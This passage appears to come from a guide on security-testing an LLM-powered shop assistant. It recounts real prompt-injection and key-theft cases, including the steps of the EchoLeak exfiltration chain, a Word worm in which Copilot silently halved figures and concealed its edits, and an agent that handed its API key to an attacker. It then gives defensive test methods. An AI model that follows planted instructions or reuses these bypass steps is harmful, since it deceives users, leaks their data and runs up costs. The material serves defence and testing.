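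More than 90% of the passages hidden in the résumés were lists of skills or invented experience, with no explicit instruction. If prompt injection means planted instructions, fewer than one résumé in 1,000 contained it. Hidden keywords are much older than language models. Website owners used white text on a white background to fool search engines 25 years ago, according to Search Engine Journal.

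But hidden text can do harm even if it contains no instructions. A supplier could add invisible text to a manual stating that a brake set fits every frame, and a search for suspicious phrases wouldn't find it. The tester can plant a false disc size in invisible text and check whether the assistant repeats it to a customer.

The share of résumés with hidden text spiked in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of these résumés kept rising because applicants sent more résumés overall. hireEZ uses both detectors in its products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

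Companies have tried something similar with AI assistants' memories. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct injection attempts from 31 companies. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened an assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The bicycle shop doesn't let links fill in a customer's question, but if it added that feature, the links would be another route to test.

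According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Barracuda published an analysis on 7 October 2026 of a phishing campaign that targeted both readers and their AI assistants. The emails included a password-protected attachment, which is hard for email scanners to inspect, and gave the password in the message. They also contained hidden text with instructions that could make an assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent.

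The sample appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox and passed filters that check a sender's reputation. Barracuda found that attackers often hide such text in HTML comments, invisible styling, encoded data or zero-width characters. The extractor test described earlier would catch most of these. The sample shows that criminals are trying this, but Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

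### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a way to steal data from it, called EchoLeak (Fortune, 2025). The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to send an email, and the employee didn't have to open it or click anything.

Aim described a chain in which each step got past a different safeguard:

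1. Delivery. The email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. Retrieval. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's search returned the email and put it in the prompt beside internal documents. A long email that covered many subjects was more likely to match the question.
3. Output. The planted text told the model to put the most sensitive information in the prompt into a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown.
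4. Display. The model wrote the address as an image, so the employee's browser requested it automatically. A Content Security Policy allowed images only from approved servers, but those included Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request.

Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers and customers didn't need to do anything. It also promised further layers of protection, but its statement gave no technical details. Outsiders can't check whether anyone used the attack before the fix, because Microsoft holds the logs.

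The last two steps would probably be the easiest to fix reliably, because the link filter and the list of approved servers are ordinary code with ordinary bugs. The detector in the first step has to judge wording, which an attacker can keep changing. Once an answer can't make the browser contact an outside server, this leak stops no matter what the email contains.

The bicycle shop can test the same route for leaking data by planting a canary with an instruction to load an image from a server the team controls. If that server receives a request, the display is unsafe. The tester should try every link format the page can display and check whether any approved server can fetch from or forward to other addresses.

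### Copilot for Word

The second Microsoft case is harder to fix because the harm happens inside the document that Copilot is supposed to write. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) showed that instructions hidden in one Word file could make Copilot alter a new document and copy the instructions into it. Måløy, a data scientist, had worked with Microsoft on the problem for 144 days before he published.

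The Hacker News reports that Måløy hid the instructions in a market analysis as small white text. Word removes colour and size before it sends text to the model, so the model received the instructions as normal sentences. When Copilot used the analysis to draft a quarterly report, it halved every financial figure, added the instructions to the end of the report in white text and mentioned neither change.

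Måløy then left out the market analysis and gave Copilot only the altered report as a source for the next quarter's. Copilot halved the new figures and copied the instructions again. An employee at that stage would be working from an internal document and have little reason to suspect it.

Copilot can also find the malicious file by itself. In Måløy's test, it searched the user's online storage for a quarterly report and picked up the market analysis from outside the folder that held the other sources. The instructions spread to a new document only when a person starts another draft and Copilot uses an infected document as a source.

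| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft. |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. |
| 3 April | Microsoft released a new editing mode, which blocked the original wording. |
| 9 April | Måløy got the attack to work again with a new instruction, this time to change financial figures. |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot to GPT-5.5. |
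| 15 July | Måløy got the attack to work with GPT-5.6, the newest model available. |
| 28 July | Måløy published his findings and said the attack still worked. |

Microsoft, however, told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026). It said it uses safeguards at several points to block malicious instructions and keep tasks in line with users' requests, and that it keeps strengthening them. It advised customers to install updates, be careful with content from unknown sources and review AI-generated text before sharing it.

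Both accounts can be true if "the findings" means the particular prompts that Måløy submitted. In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), he agrees that each fix stopped the prompts he had reported, so that he had to alter them. But he complains that he had also reported the general weakness, which remained. A team that closes a ticket when the original canary stops firing could also leave the general weakness unfixed.

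The fixes may still have made attacks harder. If a new attack took Måløy 50 attempts after the upgrade instead of five, the upgrade would have been useful, but a single successful demonstration can't show that. He withheld the full wording of his prompts, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. But Microsoft confirmed the behaviour he first reported, and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* notes that he praised the company's cooperation. The Hacker News found no CVE number for the flaw, and Måløy reported no real attacks using it.

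Måløy argues that no detector can fully solve the problem, because a model has to read a text to judge it, and by then the text has already influenced it. The argument applies to detectors that are language models. Ordinary code could compare the figures in a draft with those in its sources and mark any that differ. It would miss many other changes and flag some legitimate calculations, but it wouldn't follow instructions planted in a document.

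Removing invisible text before it reaches the model would also have stopped this version of the attack. The attacker would then have to leave the instructions where a reader might notice them.

The bicycle shop could have the same problem if its staff use the assistant to draft help articles from suppliers' manuals. The assistant could copy a planted sentence from a manual into an article, where it would remain after someone deletes the manual. To check for this, the tester can save a draft written from a planted manual, delete the manual, and search the draft's extracted text for the canary code. If the code is there, the tester can then use the draft as the only source for another article.

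Måløy suggests that generated documents should carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. That wouldn't prevent an infection, but it would help the shop find the articles it needs to remove.

### Fixes that depend on a setting or a confirmation

iTnews also describes two of Måløy's earlier Copilot findings from 2026. In one, a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, which followed the user into later sessions. Microsoft fixed that for all customers. In the other, listed as CVE-2026-55145, hidden instructions in outside emails could change meeting times in a daily summary or insert internal material into a reply to the attacker. That fix works only if the customer has switched on a label for external senders. A team that relies on a supplier's fix should therefore check whether it needs a setting, and then test with the setting on.

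Google's Gemini assistant had a comparable problem with calendar invitations. In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that an invitation could contain instructions that took effect only after the user typed a polite word such as "thanks". According to Search Engine Journal, Gemini then opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched off the lights in a real apartment.

Before the researchers published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, rules for cleaning links and detectors for planted instructions. The confirmations help even if the detectors miss an attack, because the user can refuse the action. A tester who ends each conversation after the first answer would never see a canary with a delayed trigger fire, so some trials should continue with a few ordinary follow-up messages.

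### Spending through stolen keys

In the spending cases, the attacker usually bypassed the feature. A company identifies itself to its model provider with an API key, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can call the model from another computer, and the provider will charge the company.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen API key to run up a bill of $82,314 for Google's Gemini models in 48 hours. The key belonged to a three-person software team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* is based on a Reddit post by one of the developers, who said that Google hadn't offered to reduce the bill.

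It isn't clear how the thief got the key. KPMG points to a default setting in Google Cloud that can let old keys made for services such as Maps also access Gemini. Websites often include Maps keys in their page code, where any visitor can read them. A team that uses Google Cloud should list all its keys, including those it made before it had an LLM feature, and restrict each one to the service it needs.

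METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a more complete account of a theft in March 2026. One of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal rented server, behind a web page that required a Google login. A language model had written much of the page's code. A bug silently disabled the login check, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the agents. METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI agents.

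The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits on publicly available models. The developer of those models had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that sum in cash.

METR says it took so long to notice because its staff were used to heavy use and strange error messages, the usage page didn't show some of them the requests the provider had refused, and it received no bill for the free credits. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key at the time.

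METR responded by revoking the researcher's access, replacing every key on the server and examining the server and the researcher's laptop. It later introduced security reviews for public applications, tightened its rules on where staff may keep keys, improved its monitoring and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

A feature can fail the same way if its agent can read files or settings on the server it runs on. The tester can put a fake key where the real one would be and ask the agent for it. The bicycle shop's assistant can't reveal its provider key because the application adds the key when it calls the provider, and the key isn't in the prompt or the tools. A new tool that reads files or runs commands could expose the key.

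Some thieves resell the access, a practice Google's threat researchers call LLMjacking. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* (November 2026) covers their report, which describes groups that steal keys and others that combine them into a paid service.

One group described in Google's report created extra keys in its victims' accounts, switched on more services and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. TechRadar also claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the passage it quotes from Google doesn't give a time.

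The table shows how quickly the money went in the two cases that give both a total and a duration:

| Case | Charges | Time | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in Mexico | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,715 |
| METR | About $600,000 in credits | Three weeks | $1,190 |

The bicycle shop's limits allow $14.40 an hour per user and $50 an hour for the whole feature. A thief with the provider key can call the provider directly, bypassing the code that enforces these limits. The shop could therefore receive a bill for $82,000 even if the flood test shows that every limit works.

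### Limits that still work after a theft

Once a provider key is stolen, only controls at the provider can stop the spending. The most important is a spending cap, ideally on the key itself or on its project or workspace. If the Mexican team had set a cap of $360 a month, twice its usual bill, the thief would have reached it in about 13 minutes at their average rate of spending.

A cap can let some extra spending through if the provider takes time to add up the charges:

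extra spending = spending rate × delay

With a ten-minute delay, the extra would be about $290 at the rate in the Mexican case and about $200 at the rate in METR's. A rate limit at the provider helps by capping how fast a thief can spend. A workspace limited to 40,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute can spend at most $0.16 a minute on the model in the earlier calculations, so a thief would need a whole day to spend $230. But many providers set a separate limit for each model, so the team should also set low limits for the models it doesn't use, especially expensive ones.

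If the team has only an alert and nobody reacts to it for 12 hours, a thief spending at the rate in the Mexican case can spend another $20,600. Some billing "budgets" only send alerts, so the team should check what happens when spending reaches the limit.

The cap also lets a thief take the feature down, because reaching it blocks real customers too. The team should revoke the stolen key before raising the cap, or the thief will spend the new allowance as well. The team can rehearse this on the test copy by creating a new key, switching the application to it, revoking the old key and confirming that a call with the old key fails.

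If the provider allows it, tying the key to the network addresses of the team's servers can also help, because the key then won't work from other computers. This wouldn't have stopped METR's attacker at first, because he also had access to the server that held the key.

In August 2023, an attacker gained the ability to change users' rate limits at Sourcegraph, a coding software company. According to the company, an engineer had accidentally published code containing an administrator's access token, which the attacker used to become an administrator of Sourcegraph's website. A web application appeared that let people use Sourcegraph's interface, and the language models behind it, for free. The attacker told people to create free accounts and then raised the rate limits on those accounts.

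After noticing an unusual rise in use, Sourcegraph removed the attacker's administrator access, replaced some customers' licence keys and temporarily lowered the limits for all its free users. The application's limit on every account may have worked as the developers intended, but the stolen token had permission to change it.

Attackers with broad access to a company's cloud account can do much the same at the provider. One group in Google's report got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting temporary accounts, while watching the victim's billing page to track the charges. In a May 2026 case that the security company CrowdStrike described, the attacker started with a cloud login that couldn't use the AI models, gained more permissions, switched the models on, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second (Business Standard, 2026). The provider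 may have refused many of them, so the number isn't a guide to the cost.

The right control therefore depends on what the thief has:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | Control that still works |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's account | Ask the assistant questions | The feature's own limits |
| The provider key | Call the model directly | A spending cap and rate limit on the key or workspace |
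| Administrator access to the application | Raise customers' limits | A cap at the provider that this login can't change |
| A cloud login with wide permissions | Create keys and switch on models | A cap on the whole account, which only a separate login can change |

For a small team, the separate login can be the owner's billing account, with two-step login and no keys stored on any server. The application's login should be allowed only to call one model. The team can check this by using that login on the test copy to try to create a key, switch on another model and raise the spending cap. The provider should refuse all three.

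### Failed attacks and unreported ones

Case reports can't show how often attacks succeed, because hardly anyone publishes a failed attack. The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly

reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share noticed and published

Ten reports could come from 1,000 attempts, if 10% succeed and victims publish 10% of the successful attacks. They could also come from 100 attempts, if 50% succeed and victims publish 20%. The number of reports is the same, even though attacks succeed five times as often in the second case.

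The cases above became public in different ways. EchoLeak, the Word attack and the Gemini invitation were researchers' demonstrations, and none of those accounts identifies a victim. The Mexican team was a real victim and found out from its bill. Token theft shows up on an invoice, but a customer who gets the wrong disc size from a poisoned manual will probably blame the shop or the supplier. Public records may therefore undercount injection cases relative to spending cases. METR's experience supports this explanation, since $600,000 of use went unnoticed for weeks when there was no bill.

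Finding hidden instructions can also depend on luck. In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut court used white three-point type to hide instructions to AI systems in his filings. Search Engine Journal reports that the court discovered the text because the pages had more white space than those in his earlier filings.

METR published an account of a failed attack, which is unusual because most companies would have no reason to announce a near miss. In May 2026 attackers probed its public systems, including a database interface with a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. METR found no sign that the attackers discovered the bug, which it learned about only because an independent researcher reported it.

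The bicycle shop can collect some of this missing information about its own assistant. It can log every email its code blocks, every outside link it removes and every call that exceeds a limit, along with the documents that were in the prompt each time. A few blocked emails after questions about the same manual would be a good reason to read that manual, even if no customer has complained.

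## Re-running the tests after the fixes

A fix can stop working after the next change to the product, and the team may not notice unless it keeps running the attack that exposed the problem. *LLM Security — Offensive*, the course page on attacks, lists "Fixed once, broken next release" as a common failure and attributes it to a lack of regression tests, which check whether an old fault has come back. It recommends making every injection that ever worked a permanent test.

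### Turning an attack into a test

The same 2026 university course includes a practical exercise, *Lab — Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, which takes four to five hours. Students build a deliberately weak service with a fake key in its system prompt, stubbed tools, and a function that summarises any web page. Then they work through four steps:

1. Attack. They write at least 12 attacks, three of which must work through a web page, and record the text, result and evidence for each.
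2. Defend. They remove the secret first. Then they restrict the tools, check the format of every tool call, label untrusted text, clean the output, and cap tokens and spending.
3. Re-run. They repeat every attack and write down which defence stopped it.
4. Automate. They turn each successful attack into a test that runs whenever someone changes the code.

According to the grading notes, "being unable to fully stop prompt injection is the expected result". A student who claims to have solved it has given the wrong answer. To answer correctly, the student has to identify what still gets through and show that limits on what the model can do make it harmless.

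The third step takes some care, because when one defence stops an attack, the tester can't tell whether the others work. In a flood test, the provider might refuse the extra calls while the shop's own counter is broken. The tester can switch off one defence at a time in the test copy to see whether the next one stops the attack.

Students should fix some weaknesses in the lab's sample test before copying it. Like the earlier Promptfoo example, it can mark a polite refusal as a failure, in this case when the refusal contains the words "system prompt". It also sends each attack only once, and only as a typed question, so attacks through web pages need a separate test.

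### Controls that must work every time

The size check, the rate limit and the tool permissions are ordinary code. Given the same input and starting state, they should always give the same result, so a single failure should block the release. The team can run these tests against a stub on every code change at no cost.

The tester can check tool permissions without even a stubbed model. They give the application a tool call that would email an outside address, as if the model had written it, and check that the application refuses. *LLM Safety* (2026), the course's page on defences, does this with four tool calls, including one that would delete all users.

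Each control also needs a test that it allows legitimate use. The sample program in *LLM Safety* requires a person's approval before it sends an email, but email isn't on its list of permitted tools, so it blocks the email even after the person approves. The four sample calls wouldn't reveal this because none of them has approval. The bicycle shop should test each control with a request it should allow and one it should block: inputs of 7,900 and 8,100 tokens, the tenth and eleventh calls in a burst, and emails to the customer's own address and to a stranger's.

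### Model behaviour as a rate

Suppose the model follows a planted instruction 1% of the time. A test that demands no successes in 60 trials would then fail on about 45% of runs even though nothing had changed, and developers would soon ignore it. The team needs to compare the measured rate with a threshold, based on the harm a success would do:

highest acceptable rate = acceptable loss ÷ (answers affected × cost per success)

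If a poisoned manual could reach 200 answers before anyone noticed, and each wrong part cost the shop $40, the shop could lose $8,000. If it could accept a loss of $20, the threshold would be 0.25%. The shop would then need about 1,200 trials without a successful attack, by the earlier formula for clean trials, and these would cost about $9.60. If a successful attack could injure someone or send a customer's data to a stranger, the shop shouldn't accept any success rate above zero and needs a fixed control to prevent it.

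Published thresholds are mostly judgement calls. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) give example thresholds for an assistant that writes code: more than 95% of database code passing its tests, 100% of outputs in the right format and no security violations. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own experiments by intuition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running each task 10 to 50 times and requiring a 100% pass rate for safety-critical tasks. But 50 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

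*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few trials to decide. With a 1% threshold, no successful attacks in 300 trials is a pass and 12 is a fail. One is inconclusive, because the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.8%. Adding trials until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely. A sequential test has rules for stopping early that account for this, and it reduced the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

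Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in a success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs, or $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 a run. The bicycle shop would pay $40 for 5,000 normal calls, so cost shouldn't stop it from running the trials.

A trial counts only if the model had a chance to fail. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested injection against 19 models working as agents with command-line access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but the researchers warn against treating this as robustness because a cost cap had cut its runs short.

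The shop's own limits can cause the same mistake. If the tester runs 300 injection trials from one account, the $1 daily limit stops the assistant after 125. The other 175 replies are refusals with no canary in them, and a script that checks only for the canary would count them as resisted attacks. The tester should spread the trials over several accounts or raise the limit for this test, and leave refused calls out of the total.

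### Before and after at the bicycle shop

The shop's results might look like this. The injection counts are invented, and the rest follows from the limits worked out earlier.

| Attack | Layer expected to stop it | Before | After | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted manual asks the assistant to email order details to a stranger | Code that sends email only to the address on the account | 21 of 60 trials email the stranger | 9 of 300 trials send an email, all to the customer | Unwanted emails to the customer, and false statements in answers |
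| A customer uploads a 200,000-token file | A token count before every model call | The model answers, at a cost of up to $0.48 | The application refuses before any model call | Inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, at up to $0.024 a call |
| One account sends 100 questions at once | A per-user limit and a cap of four open calls | The application accepts all 100, for $0.80 | It accepts four | Slower use up to $1 a day, and floods from many accounts up to $50 an hour |

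In the first row, the model still follows the manual's instructions 3% of the time. The shop has made the attack much less harmful but hasn't solved injection, as the lab expects. The team should keep two tests for this row, one that fails if any email goes to a stranger and another that tracks how often the model follows the manual's instructions.

### Testing attacks in combination

The three attacks can also help each other, and a team that tests them separately could miss that.

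The tester plants a manual with an instruction to look up the order again after every result. If the prompt starts at 3,000 tokens and each lookup adds 1,000, the cap of five rounds stops the loop after 25,000 input tokens, or $0.05. Without a cap, 40 rounds would cost $1.80. The tester should check what the customer sees when the cap stops the loop, and whether the cost counts against the customer's daily limit, since the customer did nothing wrong. If the shop uses a reasoning model as a guardrail, the total should include that model's tokens.

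To check whether a long document weakens the system prompt's effect, the tester puts the same planted sentence at the end of a short passage and at the end of a 7,000-token manual, then compares the success rates. Sixty trials with the manual cost about $1.20. If the rate is higher with the manual, the tester can check the log to see whether the application trimmed out the system prompt. If the system prompt is still there, the model is following it less reliably in a long input, and fixing the trimming won't help.

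To test repeated injection attempts under a rate limit, the tester uses one new account with every limit on. The tester makes all 125 of the day's calls trying to get the assistant to reveal the invented discount code or email a stranger, and revises the text after each answer. Even an attack that works 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once in 125 attempts.

Some attackers would need far fewer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that adapted its messages to each model's replies extracted all the planted secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds. If each round was a single message, the shop's limit would allow all ten in the first minute. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when application code checked the answers. So the rate limit passes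 this test if it holds at 125 calls, but the feature passes only if a successful injection does no serious harm.

### When to run the tests again

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, recommends re-running a fixed set of tests after a change of model, prompt template or search ranking, or a major update to the documents. For the bicycle shop, new tools and changes to its servers belong on the list as well:

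| Change | Tests to repeat | What may be different |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All tests that use the model, plus token counts and costs | How often the model obeys planted text, and how long its answers are |
| New system prompt | Planted documents, ordinary questions and the size ladder | The model's behaviour, and the space left for documents |
| New document source or search settings | Text extraction, retrieval and planted documents | Who can write to the prompt, and which passages reach it |
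| New tool | Tool permissions, tool loops and a canary aimed at the new tool | The worst thing a planted instruction can do |
| New host or more servers | Oversized inputs and floods | Whether all servers share one count |
| No visible change | A small sample every week | The provider's model or software |

A newer model can be more or less vulnerable to attacks than its predecessor. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 41.9% against a preview of version 3.1. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that indirect attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.6, by 40.4 percentage points.

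For a new tool, *LLM Safety* has a useful exercise in which the developer writes a paragraph about the most damage an attacker could do with full control of the model, then removes one capability to reduce that damage. If the shop adds a refund tool, the exercise will probably lead the developer to set a maximum refund and allow refunds only to the original card.

The weekly sample is meant to catch changes the provider doesn't announce. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so it could have been chance. They also cite stronger evidence from Anthropic, which reported bugs in August 2025. These included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the interface.

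*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing a fixed model version where the provider offers one, so that the team controls when it upgrades. A fixed version doesn't protect against bugs in the provider's servers, so the team should still run the weekly sample. It should also compare the average tokens per call with the previous week's, because a rise can reveal a change before it shows up on the bill.

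### Why old attacks give false comfort

Tests that reuse old attacks get easier to pass over time, even if the feature gets no safer. The patched versions of Copilot for Word blocked the prompts in Måløy's reports but not his reworded ones.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, measured a similar effect with jailbreaks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. New attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time. The same attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, but new attacks developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time. A team that upgraded and re-ran only its old attacks would have overestimated the improvement. Mitra ran the attack search only three times per model and used a small model to judge the results, so the exact figures are uncertain.

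Changing the software around the model can also stop old attacks from working. When Nguyen and colleagues moved successful attacks to a different agent program but kept the same model and task, only 22.4% still worked. Some of the others might work again after small changes.

A low attack success rate may reflect weak attacks rather than a strong defence. In *AutoDojo*, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. The team should therefore run its suite against a copy of the feature with the defences switched off. If hardly anything succeeds there either, the suite can't measure what the defences add.

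Old attacks are still worth keeping, because they catch old mistakes. Before each major release, the team can add new ones:

- Someone who didn't write the fix spends an hour trying to get around it.
- The tester rewords old canary instructions, translates them, and moves them to other file formats and routes.
- A tool such as promptfoo or PyRIT generates attacks against the current version.
- The team keeps some of the new attacks away from the person who edits the system prompt, so that the prompt doesn't end up tuned to the test.

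The baseline can also drift. *raginject* can fail a build if the share of blocked attacks drops more than a chosen amount, such as two percentage points, from an earlier run. If the team replaces that baseline after every release, ten two-point drops could add up to 20 points without failing a build. Comparing each run with the first baseline too prevents this.

### An order of work for a small team

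*LLM Safety* ranks six layers of defence by value, with limits on what the model can do first, spending limits fifth and input filters last. The lab also leaves spending caps until the end. That order makes sense for students whose agents can delete records, but a shop that rents its model should set the provider's spending cap first. Setting the cap takes minutes, and a stolen key could cost more than anything else on the list. The effort estimates in this table are rough guesses for a team that knows its own code.

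| Order | Work | Effort | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A spending cap and a restricted key at the provider | Under an hour | A bill for tens of thousands of dollars |
| 2 | No secrets in the prompt, email only to the customer's own address, no outside images or links | One day | Customer data sent to a stranger |
| 3 | Login check, size caps, per-user and total limits, a cap on tool rounds | Two or three days | Large bills and lockouts |
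| 4 | Automatic tests of these controls against a stub | One day | A later release that breaks a control |
| 5 | Planted-document trials | One day and a few dollars | Injection problems that nobody knew about |
| 6 | Labels and warnings around retrieved text, then the same trials again | A few hours | Some of the wrong answers and unwanted emails |
| 7 | A detector, or separate models for planning and reading | Days to weeks | Attacks on riskier tools |

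The third step can include a spending counter inside the application. *Cost Alerting & Budgets* (2026), another page from the course, has a short program that checks the cost of each call before making it. With a 50-cent limit, it stops a runaway loop after nine calls.

The sixth step takes little work and can help a lot. In *raginject*'s trials, adding one defence prompt raised the share of attacks that GPT-4o-mini blocked from 31% to 85%. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings against injected instructions and cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. The warnings also lowered one model's task completion by 16.9 points, so the shop should repeat its ordinary questions after adding them. Both tests used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts would probably do better.

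The bicycle shop can put off the seventh step as long as its assistant only looks up orders and emails customers at their own addresses. The shop should do that step before it lets the assistant issue refunds or act on instructions in uploaded files.
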